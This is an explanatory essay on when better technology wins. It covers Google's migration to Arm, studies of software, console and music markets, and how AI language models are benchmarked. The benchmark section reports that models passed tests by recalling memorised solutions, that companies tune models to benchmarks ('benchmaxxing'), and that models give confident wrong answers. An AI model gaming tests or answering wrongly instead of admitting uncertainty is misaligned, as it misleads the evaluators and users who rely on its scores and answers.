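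In 2020 Apple began moving its Mac computers from Intel's chips to its own Arm chips. It could make this change without persuading a whole market because no other company made Macs. Once Apple stopped selling Intel Macs, developers who wanted Mac customers had to support the Arm chips. A translator called Rosetta kept programs written for Intel Macs working in the meantime. Digital had also offered a translator, but it had no way to make developers write programs for its chips.

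Data centres are full of programs that their owners wrote themselves or can get as source code, which can be compiled again for a different type of processor. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google made its software run on Arm as well as x86. Google's teams had expected an enormous job. The company had over 100,000 software packages to consider, and often almost nothing in a package would compile for Arm at first, but a simple fix to a shared component could unblock many programs at once.

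Google used an AI model to sort the 38,156 recorded changes. Only 1 percent adapted the programs' code, while 84 percent altered the files that control how Google builds, tests and releases its software. Many of those added a single line, and a tool that generates changes in bulk produced most of them. Google then ran the Arm version of each program on a few machines and automatically withdrew it if errors increased. In the final phase, it withdrew fewer than 1 percent of the programs.

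Google also built an AI agent for the cases that needed judgement, such as a failed test. In 2025, the agent fixed 30 percent of the 245 past problems it was tested on, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. By then Google had moved about 30,000 packages and found that it didn't need to move every package to make good use of its Arm machines.

Google's experience is not typical, because Google keeps almost all its code in one place and has automatic tests for most of it. A company that buys finished programs from other firms can't recompile them and has to wait for those firms to do it.

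### How much of the market Arm has

In the first quarter of 2026, Arm had 14.4 percent of PC processors and 13.2 percent of server processors, according to Mercury Research figures in Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*. The research firm TrendForce gives Arm a higher server share for 2026, above 20 percent, up from just above 10 percent in 2025. It expects 30 percent in 2027, as 蘇 (2026) reported in October in *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*. Arm says it has passed 50 percent among the largest cloud companies, according to Wang (2026) in *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*.

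Arm's share of server revenue is much larger than its share of chips. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* that servers without x86 processors made up 44.8 percent of revenue. Nearly all of that came from Arm servers, which brought in over 95 percent of non-x86 revenue in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue*.

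Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators. One of its racks combines 36 Arm processors with a much larger number of accelerators and sells for up to $6.5 million. An ordinary server costs about $13,000, so one rack can add as much revenue as 500 of them. Customers buy these racks for the accelerators and their software platform, CUDA, so revenue is a poor measure of how many customers prefer Arm to x86.

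The count of processors is a better guide, though it includes Nvidia's chips too. TrendForce attributes Arm's growth in 2026 to rising shipments of processors designed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Arm itself. Shortages of x86 chips may also have led some new customers to choose Arm because it was available. TrendForce reports that Intel's new processors were late, that its factories couldn't fill all its orders, and that tight manufacturing capacity limited AMD's extra orders.

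### When an ecosystem advantage fails

A large library of programs stops protecting a product from competitors when buyers no longer need those programs, as on phones, or when moving the programs to a new product costs less than the new product saves. The cost of moving a program is mostly fixed, while the saving grows with the number of machines that run it. Suppose moving a company's software costs $10 million and each new server saves $500 a year in electricity and equipment. The move pays for itself in 20 years with 1,000 servers, but in about ten weeks with 100,000. This is why Amazon, Google and Microsoft moved to Arm before most of their customers had a reason to, and why cheaper recompiling makes the move practical for smaller companies.

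The saving also has to last long enough to cover the cost of switching. Alpha was roughly 50 percent faster than the Pentium Pro in 1996, but Intel had overtaken it a year earlier and could do so again. A company that rewrote its software for Alpha might have lost the speed advantage before recovering the cost. Arm's largest customers face less of this risk because they design their own processors and their software still runs on x86 if Intel or AMD pulls ahead.

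Someone also has to give programmers a reason to move first. Apple could do it by replacing every Mac model it sold, and Google by changing its own code. No one can do that for thousands of separate firms that buy software from one another. A hospital that depends on a 15-year-old x86 program whose maker has closed can't recompile it, and will probably keep buying x86 computers until it replaces the program.

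## How often does the better product win?

People remember the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS recorder because they believe the worse product won. Few people write about it when the better product wins. We therefore can't estimate how often upsets happen from a list of famous ones, since the same ten upsets could have come from twenty contests or a thousand.

Some writers have generalised from the list anyway. Steve Steinburg of the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted in Liebowitz and Margolis's *Reason* article, cited the keyboard and the video recorder as evidence that "market share and technical superiority are rarely related." The economists Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, noticed that most textbooks still relied on those two examples and that modern examples were scarce.

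To estimate how often the better product wins, researchers have to choose markets without regard to who won and measure quality the same way in all of them. Tellis and colleagues came closest to doing this in their 2009 study.

### Nineteen markets, scored from magazine reviews

One study covered 19 personal-computer markets, using data from 1982 to 1999. Most were for software, such as word processors, spreadsheets and web browsers, but the study also included internet service and microprocessors. The researchers chose computer products because network effects were thought to be strong there, which should make it hard for a better newcomer to win.

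Tellis and colleagues took their quality scores from reviews in *PC Magazine*, *PC/Computing* and *PC World*, and from *Macworld* for Mac software. Many reviews gave no number, so two trained raters converted the reviewers' words into scores from 2 to 10. A product described as "miles ahead of the competition" got 10, "a good choice" got 8, and one to avoid got 2. If the magazines skipped a product for a year, it kept its previous score.

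The scores cover reliability, convenience and ease of use as well as speed, so a program that calculated faster but was harder to operate could easily score lower. The results therefore show whether products that are better overall tend to win, not whether the fastest or most powerful ones do.

The researchers measured the size of a brand's network by adding up its market share over the previous three years. They reasoned that people replaced or upgraded their software about every three years, so older sales no longer represented active users.

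### What happened when a rival became better

Lotus had led the market for PC spreadsheets in share and quality since 1983. Microsoft launched Excel for the PC in 1987, and reviewers at first rated it lower. Excel passed Lotus in quality in 1989 and in share in 1993. That four-year gap is only a little longer than the normal replacement cycle, so most offices seem to have switched at the first or second opportunity. Excel's compatibility with Lotus helped by making it easier to switch.

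Three other contests between programs followed a similar course:

| Challenger | Market leader | Ahead in quality | Ahead in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect | WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken | Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel | Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Microsoft Word | WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

Microsoft entered the personal finance software market in 1991 with Microsoft Money. Reviewers consistently rated it below Quicken, and its market share stayed below Quicken's through 1997, when the data end, despite Microsoft's name and distribution.

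To go beyond individual stories, Tellis and colleagues compared the brands in each market two at a time. They counted a switch whenever the smaller of two brands overtook the larger in share, and did the same for quality. They found 34 switches in share:

| The brand that moved ahead in share | Number of switches |
|---|---|
| Had moved ahead in quality that year | 6 |
| Had moved ahead in quality in an earlier year | 17 |
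| Was already the better product | 7 |
| Had no quality advantage to explain it | 4 |

Quality could explain 30 of the 34 cases (88 percent) in which one brand passed another in market share, and the other four had no link to it. If buyers ignored quality, the brand that moved ahead would still be the better one roughly half the time by luck, so 88 percent is far above chance. In a separate calculation, a brand that had overtaken its rival in quality had about four times the usual odds of overtaking it in share the following year.

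A new quality leader took 2.2 years on average to become the market leader, and the slowest took five. Market leaders kept their lead for an average of 3.8 years, but that figure is probably too low. For nearly every market, it is the years of data divided by the number of leaders, so it counts the last leader's time only up to the end of the data. It also omits microprocessors and Mac spreadsheets, where the leader never changed. Including those as single periods of 18 and 10 years raises the average to 4.9 years.

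In another 18 cases, one brand overtook another in quality but no switch in share followed. In eight of them, the brand that became better was already the larger one. In four, the data may have ended too soon to show a switch. The other six involved small brands or a very brief quality advantage. These six matter most for the theory, because a network effect might keep a better product small. Tellis and colleagues didn't separate the small brands from the brief advantages, so we can't tell how many of the six fit that pattern.

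### The case of Windows

The *Journal of Marketing Research* published several commentaries with the study. Ratchford, a marketing professor, called the evidence impressive but suggested Windows and its predecessor DOS as a counterexample. They had dominated desktop computers for more than 25 years, although neither was demonstrably better than the Macintosh or Linux. Ratchford thought that network effects were probably strongest for operating systems, because the operating system determines which programs a computer can run.

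The 19 markets couldn't show this, because Tellis and colleagues treated PCs and Macs as separate markets. Their market for PC operating systems contained only DOS, Windows and OS/2. They counted six changes in the quality lead but only one in the market-share lead, when Windows overtook DOS two years after passing it in quality. Microsoft made both, and Windows could run DOS programs, so customers moved to a better product without giving up their software or supplier. We would expect so few changes in share if network effects protected the leader, though some of the six changes in quality may have favoured a product that already led in share.

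Tellis and colleagues answered many of the criticisms in their published reply, but not this one. Two of them later returned to the subject in an MIT Sloan Management Review article. They opened by asking why Linux and Apple had not made more headway against Windows, and one answer they gave was that far more programs ran on Windows.

A buyer who needed those programs had a good reason to choose Windows, even if the Mac was more pleasant to use. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) also argues that Macs were not substantially better for most users. But developers would have written those programs for the Mac if most people had owned one. So every buyer may have chosen sensibly and still ended up slightly worse off than with a different standard. None of these sources measures whether that happened.

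### What the data leave out

Ratchford also pointed out that the sample includes only launched products. If a company believes that nobody will leave the leading program, it may never develop a better one for magazines to review. *Ignore Successful Followers* (Shugan 2009) made a related point about late entrants. The graphics card maker 3dfx went bankrupt after its next cards were several months late, and its unfinished products never appeared in any statistics.

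Tellis and colleagues replied that some brands had entered with lower quality than their rivals, and that quality varies widely even in mature markets. This shows that companies launch bad products, but it doesn't answer Ratchford's concern that they may not launch all the good ones.

Reibstein objected that the analysis left out distribution and advertising. Shops prefer to stock brands that already sell, which helps the leader, but they also want the best products, and companies advertise more when they have a good product. Some of the apparent effect of quality may therefore be due to the shelf space and advertising that better products get. Tellis and colleagues agreed that these omissions probably inflated their estimate for quality, but said the omissions also inflated their estimate for network effects. They also cited other research in which advertising had only weak effects.

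Bundling is a more serious problem. Ratchford suggested that selling computers with software already installed had helped Windows, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Internet Explorer. Microsoft products were the last leaders in at least eight of the 16 markets where the study names a change of leader. Much of the sample therefore reflects the growth of one company, which also controlled the operating system, and is less varied than 19 unrelated markets would be. Microsoft Money's failure shows that controlling the operating system was not always enough, but Money also had lower ratings than its rival. To separate the effect of bundling from that of quality, we would need to know how often Microsoft won when it bundled a worse program.

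### Did reviewers reward quality or predict the winner?

The study also depends on reviewers judging products on their merits. Rossi warned that the scores would be misleading if they partly reflected a product's current or expected popularity. The rating scale gives some grounds for concern. Its top level is "a market leader that offers exceptional performance", and a reviewer's remark that a product had "a very good chance of establishing a new standard" counted towards a score of 10. If reviewers were good at predicting which products would succeed, their scores would make quality look like the cause of that success.

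Tellis and colleagues tested whether reviewers simply followed sales. A brand's earlier quality score helped predict its market share, but its earlier share did not help predict its quality score. This makes it unlikely that magazines just praised whatever was selling. However, the test can't rule out that reviewers foresaw which brands would sell. Rossi drew a comparison with a weather forecast, which predicts the weather without causing it.

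Rossi also disputed the claim that quality mattered more than network effects. In the regression Rossi considered most reliable, a one-point rise in a brand's quality score was associated with a gain of about four percentage points in its market share. The coefficient for network size was almost twice as large as the one for quality, but the two were in different units. Tellis and colleagues responded by rescaling both coefficients to reflect a typical change in each variable, which gave 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size. That supports their ranking of quality above network effects, although quality and network size together explained only about 17 percent of the yearly changes in share.

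### How copying can help the better product

In theories of lock-in, buyers who follow the crowd protect the market leader. Tellis and colleagues argued that these buyers can also speed up the leader's replacement. Some buyers follow new products closely, try them early and tell others what they found. Buyers who know little about quality then benefit by copying these early buyers.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a better brand enters a market where everyone uses a worse one, and everybody buys again in each round. A fraction *q* of buyers read the reviews and always choose the better brand. Each of the others asks three colleagues at random and buys whatever most of them use. If the better brand's share is *x*, the chance that at least two of the three use it is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, so its share in the next round will be

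*q + (1 − q)(3x² − 2x³)*

| Informed buyers | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 52% | 74% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 16% |

When 20 percent of buyers are informed, the better brand takes the whole market. Copying helps it, because the better brand would have reached only 60 percent if the other 80 percent of buyers had chosen by coin toss. But when only 10 percent are informed, too few people meet two colleagues who use the better brand, and its share never rises above a sixth. The threshold for taking the whole market is one-ninth informed, or about 11 percent. Tellis et al. acknowledged that enough buyers must care about quality, and in this example a small change in the number of such buyers decides the outcome.

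Computer magazines probably kept buyers in many software markets well informed, since anyone could read a comparison of the main spreadsheets for the price of a magazine. Buyers may be less well informed about products that experts rarely compare.

### Game consoles and the age of a generation

Video game consoles offer another test, because each console needs its own games and manufacturers introduce a new generation every few years. *Hardware quality vs. network size in the home video game industry* (Gretz, 2010) analysed yearly data from 1976 to 2003 and monthly data from 1995 to 2007. Market share was 11.4 times more sensitive to hardware quality than to network size. The number of games available was also 3.69 times more sensitive to hardware quality than to network size, so better consoles tended to attract the games they needed.

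Gretz took a different view three years later. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) studied the American console market from 1995 to 2007, looking at each stage of a console generation separately. They agreed with Tellis and colleagues that both quality and network effects influence market share. But they found that the strength of each changed as a generation aged, and that network effects could outweigh quality during the growth and maturity phases.

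The two results can both be true if the first is an average over different stages of a console generation. At the start, no new console has many owners or games, so buyers mostly compare the hardware. A few years later, one console may have many more games than a rival with a slightly better processor. A better console therefore has its best chance at the start of a generation. This may also explain why better products did well in software markets, where new versions every few years gave buyers a reason to compare products again.

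### Do groups get stuck in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, researchers can decide which product is better by setting the payoffs. Hossain and Morgan put 80 people into groups of four and had each person choose between two platforms over 15 rounds. Each group had two people of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers in a market. People earned more when members of the other type chose the same platform, and less when the other member of their own type did.

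For the first five rounds, only one platform was available, usually the worse one. In one version, each person earned 9 points a round after fees if everyone used the better platform, and 7 if everyone used the worse one. Someone alone on either platform earned 1 point.

None of the experiment's 60 small markets got stuck on the worse platform. According to HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked, the better platform gained share more slowly when it had the higher fee, but it still reached 90 percent after four rounds. When the better platform had the head start, the worse one attracted some people as a novelty for about two rounds.

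The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) that the theory of lock-in "probably should be laid to rest." Bozzo (2009) disagreed, arguing that the experiment didn't really have increasing returns of the kind David described. The objection has some merit, because the groups never grew beyond four, so a head start couldn't keep bringing in more users.

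Trying the better platform also carried little risk. A player who moved alone from the worse platform lost 6 points in that round. If the other three followed, that player gained 2 points in every later round and recovered the loss after three, with up to ten rounds to play. A typist who spends 100 hours learning a new keyboard takes a much larger risk and can't count on anyone following.

In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with 108 business students in Norway and got the same result with the original payoffs. They then changed a single payoff in each version. In the version above, they raised the payoff after fees from 8 points to 19 for a person on the worse platform with both members of the other type and nobody of their own type. The change did not affect what people earned when the whole group was on one platform, so under standard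 theory it should not have mattered.

It mattered a great deal. These are the better platform's average shares in the last set of rounds, when people had the most experience:

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, with the higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| Worse, with the lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| Better | 99% | 51% |

People who had once earned the large payoff on the worse platform tended to choose that platform again. But these groups had not settled on the worse platform either. From one round to the next, 27 percent of people changed their choice, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland therefore didn't consider these failures examples of lock-in. However, they found that a head start for the worse platform made people 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one.

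Other experiments show why the comparison must include price and differences in taste. In one, as Brown and Morgan describe it, groups settled on the low-quality platform when the high-quality one was so expensive that it left them worse off. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found in *Competing Matchmakers* that markets moved entirely to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. According to Kellogg Insight, two platforms could coexist only if each suited one type of person much better, and dating sites for particular communities are a real example.

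### When people can see what is popular

The participants in these experiments knew exactly what each platform would pay, but people choosing music have to find out what they like, and popularity affects what they try. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

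Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads as their measure of a song's quality. They randomly assigned the other visitors to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the researchers could in effect run history eight times from the same starting point. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most popular songs at the top.

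Showing download counts made successful songs more successful and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Better songs did better on average, the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts (2007), in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five for success, compared with about 10 percent by luck alone.

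In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Watts and Salganik later reversed the songs' popularity ranking and showed the false version to 12,207 people. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular lost ground.

The download counts mainly affected which songs people noticed and tried. This was not a network effect in the economists' sense, because a song doesn't become more useful when strangers download it. Popularity can have a similar effect on technology when there are too many products to try, as in an app store that lists the most downloaded apps first. This is less likely when buyers use a magazine review to compare three spreadsheet programs.

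### A rough figure for software

The 88 percent figure measures how often brands that gained the lead in market share were better. For a company with a better product, it is more useful to know how often becoming better leads to winning, which can be estimated from the study's counts. In 23 cases, a brand overtook a larger rival in quality and then in share. In six others, the brand was small or its quality advantage was brief, and it didn't overtake its rival in share. Leaving out brands that were already larger and cases where the data may have ended too soon, the better product won in 23 of 29 cases, or 79 percent.

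In markets for personal computer software in the 1980s and 1990s, a product that reviewers came to rate higher overall than a larger rival went on to outsell it about four times in five, usually within a few years. With only 29 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The rate for all better products is probably lower, because some never reached the market.

The estimate applies best to products that people replace every few years, that experts compare publicly, and that can read their rivals' files. Reibstein noted that frequent upgrading favours quality. The estimate applies less well to operating systems, since a new one may not run the programs people already own. The Windows example suggests that the better operating system wins less often. The evidence gives no single rate for consoles, because a console's chances depend on when in a generation it arrives.

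None of these studies covers technologies that last for decades, such as power stations and railways. A utility that regrets its choice of reactor may have to keep it for forty years, rather than switching at the next upgrade as an office could from Excel back to Lotus.

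## Is the AI model with the highest benchmark score the most useful one?

Magazine reviewers in the 1980s and 1990s judged a spreadsheet program as a whole, including how easy it was to use. Buyers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. A benchmark measures technical performance, so it is more like a processor's speed test than a magazine review. The model with the highest score may therefore not be the best one for a particular job.

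### How testers produce a score

A tester gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions and marks the results. A program can check a number against the known answer or run tests on a piece of code. Another AI model usually marks written work against a list of criteria. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers often repeat each task. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. With three attempts at each, a model that succeeds 133 times out of 198 scores 67 percent.

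The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories: office work, coding, science and general questions. These were the top five models after Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, each at its highest effort setting:

| Model | Company | Intelligence Index |
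|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | About 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Slightly above 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |

The order of the other four comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from the company's page on that model, and Neon's small gain over Carbon comes from Artificial Analysis (2026).

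The ranking depends on the weights, as it did with Maynes's sofa beds. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 overall, 12 points behind the leader, but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in early September, but GPT-6 Astra was ahead after the company changed its tests.

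A new model can also improve overall but get worse at a particular job, so the overall score can mislead someone who needs the model for that job. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents. The drop was mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

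### When a test wears out

Benchmarks lose their value when the best models solve nearly everything, because the scores then bunch together at the top. They also lose value when the questions and answers get into the models' training data, because a model can then repeat a remembered answer without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

Until early 2026, companies routinely quoted scores on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified when they released a model. The model has to fix 500 real problems in the code of 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI published the test in 2024 but withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

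OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the test. For at least 59.4 percent of those, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that always wrote correct code might have scored only 84 percent. The top score had already reached 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and a model that remembered the original solution might pass even a faulty check.

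OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that test too and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

Companies can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks at the expense of other work, which critics call benchmaxxing. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) describes an accusation of this kind in a South Korean government programme to develop national AI models. Motif 3 had the highest Intelligence Index score of the entrants, 47, but was eliminated after an assessment that included other criteria. This shows that the index and a broader assessment can give different results, though it doesn't prove the accusation.

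Testers now keep more of their questions secret. Private questions or answers account for 60 percent of the Intelligence Index. Testers also remove questions that have become too easy, which can make a lead look larger. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, because seven leading models solved the other 30 on every attempt. Suppose two models solve all 30 easy questions, but one solves 28 of the 40 hard ones and the other solves 20. They score 83 and 71 percent on the full test, but 70 and 50 percent on the hard questions alone. Removing the easy questions widens the gap even though the models haven't changed, and a buyer whose work resembles those easy questions would notice no difference between the two.

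### The software around the model

Testing a model requires software, called a harness, that gives the model tasks and carries out its actions. The harness also determines what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3 percent with the standard one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

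ARC Prize uses the same minimal standard harness for every company's models, and it lets a model keep any notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the history when it gets too long. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000 with the adapted harness and 62.7 percent for $26,000 with the standard one.

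OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex also preserve this reasoning, so the adapted harness is closer to what its customers use. That is a good argument for someone thinking of buying ChatGPT, but a score from a company's own harness is hard to compare with a rival's score from the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who builds a product on GPT-6.2 Astra may get performance close to either of its scores, depending on whether the product preserves the reasoning.

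### Code that works and code that people accept

A customer may reject work that passes a test. The maintainers of an open-source software project decide which proposed changes to merge into it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' judgements. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. If a model scored 60 percent, therefore, maintainers might have merged its work on only about 30 percent of the problems.

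AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the changes. METR also pointed out that, unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. A rejected change may need only a few more minutes of work, so it is not necessarily worthless.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark built around a maintainer's decision whether to merge code. The coding company Cognition released the first version in June and version 2.0 in October. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks in real projects. An attempt gets zero if it fails any check that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise, its score is based on a list of quality criteria.

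In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46 percent, and three other models scored 42 percent. A four-point lead on 132 tasks is a difference of about five tasks, so it is weak evidence that one model is better. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores are a better guide than the 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for someone who wants finished code. They are still an approximation, because an AI model applies the quality criteria. Maintainers helped build the benchmark but don't review each attempt.

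### Do programmers finish sooner with AI?

A programmer who uses AI has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. Researchers therefore have to measure people at work to find out whether AI saves time overall. METR did this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. Most tasks took an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The programmer Simon Willison reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

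The result may not have applied to all the developers' work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant also predicted that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished about 18 percent faster with AI. For the 47 new participants, the gain was 4 percent, which could easily have been chance. But in February 2026, METR called the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers were the ones who gained most from AI, the experiment underestimated the benefit.

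*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a gain of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so they had some idea of where it would help. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR thought developers were probably gaining more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but had only very weak evidence of how much more.

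The first trial is out of date because its models were far less capable than those of late 2026. It still gives good reason not to judge a tool's usefulness by how fast people feel they are working, because its participants were wrong about whether AI helped them at all.

### What a wrong answer costs

If a score counts only correct answers, a model does no better by saying it doesn't know than by answering wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that counts wrong answers separately. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

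The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. On the rest of those questions, the model gave a partial answer or responded that it didn't know.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the first figure in its November ranking, the two for Gemini in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

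Suppose model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly and answers 59 percent of the rest wrongly. Out of 100 questions, it gets 60 right and 23.6 wrong, and declines to answer the other 16.4. Model B answers 50 percent correctly and 4 percent of the rest wrongly. Out of 100 questions, it gets 50 right and 2 wrong, and declines to answer the other 48.

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −*c*, and no answer 0, then A is worth 60 − 23.6*c* and B is worth 50 − 2*c*. The two are equal when 21.6*c* = 10, so B is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about 0.46 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

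| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 54.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.46 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 36.4 | 48 |
| 3 | −10.8 | 44 |

Someone who wants pub quiz ideas and will check each answer loses little from a wrong one, and should prefer A. A pharmacist asking about drug interactions should prefer B. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, using A is worse than not asking at all.

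Users face a similar choice between real models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy when AA-Omniscience v1.1 came out, at 68 percent. But its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of 11 percent, which implies that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 54 percent as much harm as a right answer does good.

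The Intelligence Index takes guessing into account, but avoiding wrong answers counts for only 5 percent of the total. That weighting suits an average of many uses better than it suits work like a pharmacist's, where a wrong answer can harm someone.

### Cost and waiting time

Leading models also differ greatly in what they cost to use. In October, Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task in the Intelligence Index:

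| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

At a higher effort setting, a model does more work before it answers, which costs more. The highest setting raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 23 points and multiplied its cost by ten. Someone with about a dollar to spend per task would have done much better with GPT-6.1 Sol than with the leading model at low effort.

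A small lead in score can be poor value. Suppose the index score were the percentage of a company's tasks that a model completes successfully. On 100 tasks, the top version of Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $877 more than GPT-6.1 Sol and succeed three or four more times, so each extra success would cost between $220 and $290. That might be cheap for finding an error in a large contract, but it would be far too expensive for sorting customers' emails. The comparison is only rough because scores are not really success rates.

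The cost of achieving a given score can also fall quickly. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15 percent of Astra's cost.

A model's speed also affects how useful it is. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.6 minutes for models in a similar price range. If a person whose time costs $100 an hour waits for the result, the extra 6.6 minutes cost $11, which is more than the task itself costs, but they cost nothing if the model works overnight. GPT-6 Astra at this setting also took 214 seconds to start its answer, which would be too slow for a telephone help service, however good the answer was.

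### What a general score can tell a buyer

Despite these problems, a high overall score is a good sign. Models that do well on one difficult benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects are different. Artificial Analysis' October results show this for two leading models and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Model | Expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | Physics problems (CritPt v2) |
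|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | 34% | 45% |

The two leaders swap places from test to test, but both beat Kimi by at least 16 points on all three. Kimi's win on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is an exception.

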